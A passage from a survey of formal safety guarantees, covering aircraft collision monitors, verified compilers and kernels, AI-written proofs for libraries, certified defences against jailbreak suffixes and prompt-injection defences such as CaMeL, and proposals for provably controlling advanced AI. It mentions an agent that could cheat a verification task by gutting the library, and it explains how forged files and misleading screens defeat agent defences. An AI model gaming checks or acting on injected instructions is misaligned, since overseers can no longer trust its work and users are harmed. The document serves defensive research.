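The US Air Force has a much clearer record for its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). The jet fell from over 3 miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when it automatically rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

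Auto GCAS uses GPS and altitude data to predict the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot, and if the pilot does nothing, it flies the recovery and then hands back control. It works only if the position and map are accurate and the jet can still perform the manoeuvre. Its environment and fallback are simpler than a car's, because terrain does not move and the aircraft usually has room to climb.

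Shapiro reports extensive testing of Auto GCAS but mentions no proof. By autumn 2010, the Air Force's researchers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below 0.2 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). A rate of 0.2 per cent would be far too high for a system in constant control of an aircraft, but Auto GCAS acts only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground, so even a much less reliable version would save most of the pilots.

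The greater danger is that the system might take over when nothing is wrong. Its requirements therefore rank "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. A pilot must be able to fly low and in close formation without the system intervening.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of accidents in which a working F-16 flies into the ground. Such accidents cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Counts of aircraft saved vary because someone has to judge what would have happened without the system. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22s as saved, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, accepts only one. Differences in the data available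 on each incident and in the software version seem to explain the disagreement.

Public sources do not seem to describe any crash caused by a failure of Auto GCAS, but air forces may not publish every fault. In 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* mentioned that the squadron that had tested the system was still testing fixes for problems found in service.

The system had worked since the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a flawed analysis of accidents. In 2001, a test pilot and a photographer died in an F-16 that did not have the system. A squadron commander quoted by the U.S. Air Force said it could have saved them. A review that began in 2003 added the flying hours missing from the earlier analysis and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

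The Air Force has Auto GCAS on all its active F-22s, nearly all its F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel would soon install it on its F-16s.

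### Flight tests on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 modified for testing autonomous flight. Learned controllers have flown it, including in mock dogfights in 2023 with safety pilots on board. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used it to test a monitor based on barrier functions. The monitor can supervise a human or a learned controller, but a human flew all these tests.

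The monitor repeatedly simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the monitor steps in. Suppose h is the time to spare in seconds and β is 0.2. The fallback's share of control, λ, is then 2 per cent when h is 20, 37 per cent when h is 5, and 100 per cent when h is zero.

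In September 2024, the aircraft completed 14 tests over five flights. The monitor had to enforce various combinations of limits: a virtual boundary, a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet, a maximum altitude of 22,700 feet, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g. Pilots tried to break the limits, in one test repeatedly over ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the boundary or the altitude limits, although it bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against them.

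Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but the aircraft slightly exceeded the g-limits in some of them. The monitor kept its commands within the limits, but its model did not allow for the aircraft overshooting a command. The real control system was more complicated and overshot by a fraction of a g. The theorem failed to apply for the usual reason, an inaccurate model, though both the error and the violation were small. Singletary and colleagues suggest setting the commanded limit slightly lower or using a more detailed model of the controls.

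## Verified software in use

Ordinary software operates in a simpler environment than an aircraft does, mainly a processor and its memory, which engineers built to follow written rules. The program also stays the same until somebody changes it. Proofs about such programs have held up well, and when verified software has failed, the cause has usually been a false assumption in the proof.

### How a computer checks a proof

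Engineers often use a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle to prove theorems about software. They write both the theorem (for example, that a program never reads outside its own memory) and its proof in the same formal language. A small program called the proof checker tests every step of the proof against a fixed list of logical rules. One rule allows the step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". The checker rejects the proof if any step fits no rule.

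A proof checker tests a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Users don't have to trust the proof itself, because a checker verifies it, but they still rely on a trusted base. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides this base into the statement of the theorem, the model of the machine, and the checker together with the computer it runs on. The checker cannot establish whether the first two are correct.

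### Testing a verified compiler at random

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions. CompCert, a C compiler from 2005, comes with a Rocq proof that the instructions it produces do what the C program specifies. The proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, compared CompCert with ordinary compilers. Their program, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with only one correct result under the rules of C. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler had made an error.

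"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some programs and silently mistranslated others. At first this included CompCert, a formally verified compiler, but its errors were outside the part that the proof covered. Some were in the unverified front end, which converts the C text into the simpler form where the proof began.

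One bug in CompCert, a verified C compiler, came from its model of the PowerPC processor. Some PowerPC instructions store a memory offset in a 16-bit field, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. The model didn't include this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction with an offset outside that range. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, caught the error.

By early 2011, Csmith had found mistranslations in every compiler in the study except the newest version of CompCert, which it had tested for about six years of processor time. In every other compiler, it had found errors in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert's proof covers the same stages in CompCert.

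A more recent test had a similar result. Linux can run small programs inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, and one way to make this safer is to require each program to come with a certificate that the kernel checks. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for these certificates. Its developers wanted to test what their proof assumes to be correct, such as the compiler that turns Keel's C code into machine instructions. They randomly altered about 64 million certificates and gave them to Keel and to an existing checker called BCF. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same certificates exposed at least five bugs in BCF, two of which no other method had found.

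### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even if messages go missing or a machine fails. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

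Most of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the protocol, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, a crash while the server was saving its state could destroy data, but the proof assumed that saved data would still be there after a restart. None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common even in mature unverified systems.

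A few bugs were in specifications or in the tools that ran the verification. One tool could report success after the program searching for the proof had crashed. This bug could make any proof from the tool worthless, but it is easy to test for. Fonseca and colleagues recommended testing the unverified parts and built tools to do so.

### The cost and record of seL4

The seL4 kernel has a proof that its C code behaves exactly as specified for every input. Lim and colleagues estimate that the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 for each line of code.

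Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that testing and early use exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began, and that the proof exposed another 144.

The best-documented trial of seL4 in the field took place in February 2017, when Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter flew itself under cyberattack, with a safety pilot on board who did not touch the controls. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2018) describes the flight. The attackers used malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. They took over some of the helicopter's subsystems, but seL4 kept these apart from the rest, and the attack did not affect the safety of the flight.

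One staged attack can't establish a failure rate, and there seems to be no published count of seL4's faults per year of use. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that both CompCert and seL4 have had bugs despite extensive peer review. Still, seL4 has flown in an aircraft, while the neural networks for ACAS Xu apparently never have.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Twenty person-years of verification work is too much for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. A library is code that other programs call on, for example to read an image file.

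The project avoided writing specifications by hand. Many libraries already have a "fuzz harness", a short test program that passes random bytes to the library to see whether it crashes. The procedure, as Lim and colleagues describe it, was:

1. Compile the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple set of instructions. For code in C or C++, add checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
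2. Generate the theorem automatically from this program and from formal models of RISC-V and Linux. The theorem is, in essence, that the test always passes.
3. Have a Claude agent write a proof in Rocq, and run the checker on it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, let it repair the library, generate the theorem again for the repaired program and prove that.

An agent could cheat at the last step by rewriting the library so that it does nothing and therefore never crashes. To guard against this, the project penalized repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and logged every repair for auditing.

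The resulting theorems cover 239 harnesses. They guarantee that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without an invalid memory access or a failed check, whatever the modelled operating system does and wherever it places the program in memory. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. If a harness compresses a file, decompresses it and compares the result with the original, the theorem guarantees that the two match.

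The agents found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing is unlikely to find because only inputs of tens of megabytes can trigger them. One was a security flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). When a library's bug has been repaired, the theorem covers only the repaired version, so it doesn't protect users with older copies.

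Other groups published similar work within weeks. In September, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel on RISC-V with AI agents* reported a proof about xv6, a small operating system. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents, called AlphaProof Code, had written over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a figure of 6.5 million lines and adds that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of Signal's library.

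| Software | Size of the code | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| Library harnesses | about 18,000 instructions each | about 600,000 each | – |

The times are not directly comparable, because the xv6 figure counts calendar days and leaves out how many agents were working. The AI-written proofs are also long, at 240 lines for each line of xv6's code. The length matters little to human readers, because a program checks the proofs, but generating them costs money. Lim and colleagues put the cost of running the models first in their list of what must improve before verification can become routine.

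### What the library proofs leave out

The machine model excludes most real computers. Anthropic acknowledges that people mostly run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The verified programs run on RISC-V with a simpler library called musl. A compiler produces different instructions for each processor, so a theorem about one set does not apply to another.

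*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder it is to verify code for the more common x86 processors than for RISC-V. A routine that compares two strings takes 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V. The version that glibc chose for the team's x86 processor takes 316, with 45 jumps. The team nevertheless proved a security property of a complete x86 program in about six weeks. The theorem assumes a specific processor, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It does not rule out a crash during startup.

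A fuzz harness usually calls a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues use a made-up library to show how a bug can survive a valid proof. The library lets a program open a stream of data, read it in pieces and close it. Its read function should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but instead limits it to the stream's total size. Suppose a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream, then asks for 40 more. Only 24 are left, so the second read takes 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream, which may contain secret data.

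The harness for this library reads once and closes the stream. The total and the remainder are the same on a first read, so the harness never crashes, and a prover can show this for every input up to 64 megabytes. The proof and the "verified" label would both be correct, but a programmer would be wrong to think the label covered the whole library.

Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that treat their input as a list of calls to the library, in any order and with any values that its documentation allows. They used AI agents to write such harnesses for 29 libraries and checked them by hand. A proof about one of these harnesses would cover every program that uses the library as documented, but the prover would have to handle sequences of calls of any length. They published the harnesses as open proof challenges.

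Even these harnesses would miss many errors. A bank's program could send money to the wrong account without accessing forbidden memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break implicit rules about how the software should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can rule them out only if someone first states those rules explicitly.

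### Does cheap proof move the difficulty elsewhere?

In the late 1970s, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program proofs would never earn the trust that mathematical proofs do. Mathematicians believe a theorem because many people have read its proof, discussed it and used it, and nobody would do that with thousands of tedious lines about a program. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits their argument now that AI has made verification popular. Proof checkers have made it possible to trust a proof without this scrutiny, but people still need to read and discuss the theorem it proves.

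Keles thinks people used to do this reading. Researchers who verified a compiler or kernel staked their reputations on the result, reviewers examined it closely, and others built on it. By Keles's rough guess, AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can handle. Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of using the phrase.

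Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect evidence that language models write unreliable specifications. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the protocol Etcd uses. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Nearly all the leading models' specifications in that benchmark were grammatically correct, but only about 46 per cent matched the code.

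A model that translates mathematics into Lean can also make a false statement provable. Tolmach and Klaus give the example "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. A model translated this claim with x as a whole number, which the original didn't specify. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that 3ˣ⁺² = 51. This error was most common in the models that were best at translating true statements.

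These results support the claim that specification is now the harder part, at least when the same model writes the program's description, the theorem and the proof. The library project avoided that problem by generating its theorems automatically, which meant proving something narrower.

Optimists reply that AI has removed much more work than remains. The verification company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can automate the most difficult and time-consuming parts of verification, which would allow wider use. That is a good argument that verification will take less work, but it doesn't address the risk of proving the wrong theorem. The cryptography company Succinct describes more relevant experience in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds,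 and a full cryptographic protocol can require a reviewer to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Reviewing these was still significantly easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

Leip adds that engineers can reuse a model of a processor for every later program, so they have to check it only once. Each program needs a new specification, but it is much shorter than the proof. Both replies assume that a competent person actually does this checking.

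### Why these assumptions were easier to meet

The environment model is easier to get right for software because manufacturers design processors to match a written description. Engineers can also run the same instructions on a chip and in the model and compare the results. Models still contain errors. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in the published RISC-V model it relied on. But correcting that model helps every later proof that uses it, whereas a better map of the reflective surfaces in one hallway doesn't help in the next hallway.

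Sensing hardly matters for these proofs because a program receives exact bytes, whereas the racing car received a LiDAR scan with some rays missing. The theorem about a library covers every input up to its size limit, so it doesn't depend on future inputs resembling past ones. It also doesn't require an engineer to guess a Lipschitz constant or an RKHS norm.

The operating range is also easy to enforce, because a program can count the bytes in a file and refuse anything of 64 megabytes or more. A car has no equally reliable way to tell whether the vehicle in front has better grip on the road.

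Specifications were easier to write only where people had already agreed on what the software should do. CompCert's developers could draw on the C standard. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published definition. No document defines which arrangements of pixels show a black swan. Some ordinary software also lacks an agreed specification, and Keles doubts that anyone can give a single definition of correctness for a user interface.

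Verification has improved threat models the least. Row-hammer attacks can still change memory in ways that a proof about software rules out, and a processor can leak secrets through how long its operations take. Proofs can also leave gaps when verified code depends on a learned component. For example, the theorem for the verified robustness certifier written in Dafny does not cover rounding in the network. Plans to contain advanced AI inside verified software would face the same limit, because the proof would cover the container but not the AI inside it.

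## Guarantees for language models and their agents

A language model can receive almost any text, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so nobody can prove that everything it might write is safe. Researchers have instead adapted older methods in two narrower ways. One extends the certificates for image classifiers to guarantee that a program still recognizes a harmful request after an attacker adds text to the request. The other uses ordinary code to limit the model's actions, much as a run-time monitor limits a learned controller, and proves nothing about the model itself. The second approach is closer to everyday use, partly because people can check more of its assumptions.

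### Erase-and-check

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can sometimes defeat this training by adding a string of gibberish found by a search program. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which GPT-3.5 refused as few as 16 per cent of harmful requests when 20 tokens (words or parts of words) were added.

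Unlike the faint changes that image certificates cover, an added string is in plain sight and may be longer than the request itself, so Kumar and colleagues limit the number of added tokens instead. Their procedure, erase-and-check, relies on a safety filter, a separate program that labels a text as harmful or safe. To guard against up to d tokens added at the end of a request, it works as follows:

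1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat this until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose the filter recognizes a request as harmful, and an attacker adds at most d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly the original request, so the procedure must reject the prompt. For a whole set of harmful requests, this gives

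share of attacked requests rejected ≥ share of original requests that the filter recognizes

The right-hand side involves no attack, so Kumar and colleagues only had to test the filter on ordinary harmful requests. The language model Llama 2, acting as the filter, recognised 92 per cent of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, recognised all 120 in its test set. These detection rates are also the certified rates. Feizi, a co-author, calls the method an adaptation of de-randomised smoothing, which checks every altered copy of an input, whereas randomised smoothing checks a random sample.

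If the attacker can add tokens elsewhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try many more erasures. The table gives the number of checks for a prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of which may come from the attacker.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

For scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt to guard against two tokens and 28 seconds to guard against six.

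More checks also mean more false alarms, because a single wrong label rejects a harmless prompt. If each check had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject 2 per cent of harmless prompts and 1,811 checks would reject 84 per cent. Real errors are far from independent, and DistilBERT still accepted 98 per cent of harmless prompts when guarding against blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training examples included harmless prompts with pieces missing. Llama 2 became noticeably less accurate with blocks longer than 12 tokens.

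### Rewording, and errors in the filter

The procedure inherits the filter's mistakes. With Llama 2, the theorem does not cover the 8 per cent of harmful requests that the filter misses before any attack. DistilBERT caught all 120 requests in its test, but it could still miss about 2.5 per cent of similar ones, and perhaps more of requests unlike those in the test set. A filter that labelled every text harmful would have a perfect guarantee, so the guarantee is useful only if the filter is also accurate on harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured that accuracy but did not prove it.

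The threat model is a bigger limitation, because the theorem covers only attacks that add a few tokens to a request. If an attacker rewords the request, erasing tokens cannot recover the original, and the theorem does not apply. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. Image guarantees have a similar gap for rotations and stickers, but rewording is even easier, since anyone who can write can do it. A filter's owner can estimate its accuracy by testing it on new requests, but nobody can check that attackers will only add a few tokens, because attackers choose their own methods.

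Later certificates have relaxed some assumptions but kept a limit on the size of the change. SmoothLLM, another method from 2023, applies randomised smoothing to prompts by changing characters at random. Its proof assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this certainty with a probability estimated from data. It also mentions the separate threat of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

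*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies against changes to a limited number of tokens by randomly deleting tokens from the part of the prompt that can vary. On Llama 3, the method reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent and kept 94.1 per cent of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3 per cent for older methods that alter characters. The 1.2 per cent was measured by running known attacks and is not part of the guarantee.

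*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that certifying against changed tokens is much harder than certifying against added endings. The paper adds that a certificate against added endings must hold for every ending length up to the limit. For example, a defence that always deletes the last two tokens may stop every two-token ending but still fail against a one-token ending.

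There may be no efficient general way to certify that no prompt will make a model leak forbidden information. Once someone finds such a prompt, others can easily confirm that it works. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that certifying the absence of any such prompt, up to a given length, is co-NP-complete. Unless NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast verifier working from short certificates can be both sound and complete for every model. Particular models could still be easier to certify. There seems to be no public report of a commercial chatbot that relies on this kind of certificate.

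### CaMeL

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read a mailbox or send money. Even if the user is honest, someone else can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Filters help, but Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99 per cent of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent.

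Willison had proposed in 2023 to split the agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this idea into CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
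2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, finds the address and returns it in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the address gets the same labels.
5. Before each tool runs, a policy written in code checks the labels on its inputs. Here the address came from an untrusted email, so unless it is already on a trusted list, the interpreter asks the user to approve the message.

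If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards mail and the planning model never reads the email. The attacker can still try to make the reading model return the wrong address, so the policies are needed.

The guarantee is therefore that the agent can take only actions that its plan allows and that break no policy. It does not depend on how the models were trained or on whether they can recognize an attack.

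### What the restrictions cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori, on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Both agents separate planning from reading. Each agent attempted 16 tasks three times with each model.

| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
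|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |

Each completion rate is based on only 16 tasks, so it is uncertain by about 19 to 27 percentage points either way. Still, CaMeL's rate fell by nearly half with both models when the policies were on. Garby and colleagues also cite a separate test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

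Separating the two models stopped over 99 per cent of these attacks without any policies. In two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain. These results may understate how much the policies help, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance, and a determined attacker would target the cases that separation does not cover.

Separation itself can lower task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with no policies in force. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent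 can add a step when it gets an unexpected result, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in the program.

### Forged bills, false screens and teams of agents

CaMeL's labels record where data came from, not whether it is true. In both successful attacks on Randori, an attacker replaced a file, and a user then asked the agent to read the file and make the payment it described. The same kind of attack succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's developers consider it outside their threat model. A policy could forbid all payments based on files, but the agent could then never pay a genuine bill that arrived as a file.

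False data can also determine which branch of a plan the agent follows. This matters most for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading unrestricted ones. A misleading web page cannot add a step to the plan, but it can trick the reading model into choosing a branch that suits the attacker. Policies help little here, because the same click may close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

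The guarantee for a single agent does not extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built systems in which one agent passes work to another, each running CaMeL. The first agent correctly handled untrusted text as data, but could then include it in its message to the second agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request. Each agent still followed its own plan, but the second agent's request did not come entirely from a trusted user, as the guarantee assumes. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any such team with a tool that returns untrusted data has this weakness.

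Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across the five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2 per cent with ordinary CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without a defence, so researchers can no longer use this benchmark to tell whether the strongest models need one. But Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

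### Who can check CaMeL's assumptions

Like the monitors for cars and aircraft, CaMeL needs a safe fallback and a correct reading of its situation, which in this case consists of the labels. Each tool's developer has to decide whether the tool's output is trustworthy, and a reviewer can inspect those decisions one by one. The interpreter must then pass the labels on correctly, but CaMeL's does not always do so. For example, Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string made it count as trusted. CaMeL's developers released it without a proof that its tracking is sound, and they called formalization a "crucial direction" for future work.

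Randori runs on an interpreter that Garby and colleagues verified in Lean. Their main theorem is, roughly, that untrusted or secret data cannot influence anything that is supposed to be independent of it, except by preventing the program from finishing. To keep the agent useful, they let its planner mark specific untrusted data as acceptable before the agent reads it. Both successful attacks used this exception, and blocking it lowered the completion rate by about 10 to 12 percentage points in the two models tested without it. The theorem also depends on the tools' developers labeling sources correctly and putting checks in the right places.

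CaMeL's fallback is to refuse an action, which is harmless for a single email but can leave a longer job half done. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by checking the plan before any tool runs. Its program converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If it finds one, it returns the path as a counterexample to the planner, which can try again. The check can reject safe plans because it allows for more repetitions of a loop than could happen. Rules that depend on actual data must still be checked when the plan runs.

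Policies are the hardest assumption to check, because somebody has to decide in advance what the agent may do with each kind of data. A company's security staff might manage this, but Willison doubts that ordinary users can, and admits that he has trouble with such rules after two decades in the field. Asking the user each time doesn't solve the problem, because people who see too many approval requests start to accept them all. The guarantee then depends on a tired user noticing errors such as a wrong address.

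### Products in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no public account of CaMeL running in a product, but developers can use a similar system called FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Like CaMeL, it labels data and enforces policies in code. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also built prototypes for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot CLI. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES deliberately does not track secrets that leak through a program's choice of branch, so its confidentiality guarantee is weaker than Randori's.

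The agent in Google's Chrome browser uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check the first model's output. Google describes this design as "inspired partially" by CaMeL. The first model still reads web pages while it plans, which Google acknowledges leaves it vulnerable to prompt injection. The critic is also a learned model, so there is no proven limit on how often it will approve a harmful action.

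## Proposals to make advanced AI provably safe

Systems such as CaMeL limit a language model's actions without proving anything about the model itself. Some researchers want similar limits on AI systems more capable than any person, and on the chips, laboratories and machines those systems might use.

The main proposals come from two papers, both of which are research plans rather than reports on finished systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a broader family of methods, some of which limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

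### Machines that refuse unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. A proof checker can therefore be used to accept or reject programs written by an untrusted AI. The checker can be very simple. For MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, it takes only about 300 lines of Python.

Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, an arrangement that dates from a 1998 thesis by the computer scientist George Necula. It works as follows:

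1. The owner of a machine publishes a specification that every program on the machine must meet.
2. A supplier, which may be an untrusted AI, sends a program together with a formal proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small checker on the machine tests every step of the proof.
4. The machine runs the program if the proof is valid and refuses it otherwise.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this check into hardware, so a processor physically cannot run code without a valid proof. "Provable contracts" would extend the check from programs to actions, such as a drone taking off. "Meta-contracts" would control changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

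Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their plan with a terrorist group that asks an AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under the plan, the design program would release only designs proved safe for people. The data centre would not run uncertified AI programs, and neither the DNA synthesizer nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. The attack would have to get past all of these checks. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the processors that run AGI and the factories that make them.

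Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to help discover algorithms, which AI would then turn into ordinary code with proofs. They do not expect anyone to verify large networks directly, because the inner workings of a language model appear "far too messy". One way to extract the algorithms is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. Extraction may be the most demanding part of the plan, because it would have to capture abilities that nobody can yet express as code. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that trained networks translate languages and generate images better than any program people know how to write.

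Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI because they think that if no proof of safety exists, hostile AGIs will very likely find a weakness and exploit it. They also distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people have good reason to be confident beforehand. This supports the claim that only proof can guarantee control, but people might still achieve control without a guarantee. The F-16's ground-avoidance system has saved pilots, apparently without any proof, although it doesn't face an adversary searching for weaknesses, as a hostile AGI might.

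### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" with Dalrymple and 14 others, including Clark Barrett, who helped build the verifier Reluplex. The paper calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts. The world model, the paper's name for the environment model, describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows how far the system meets the specification within that model.

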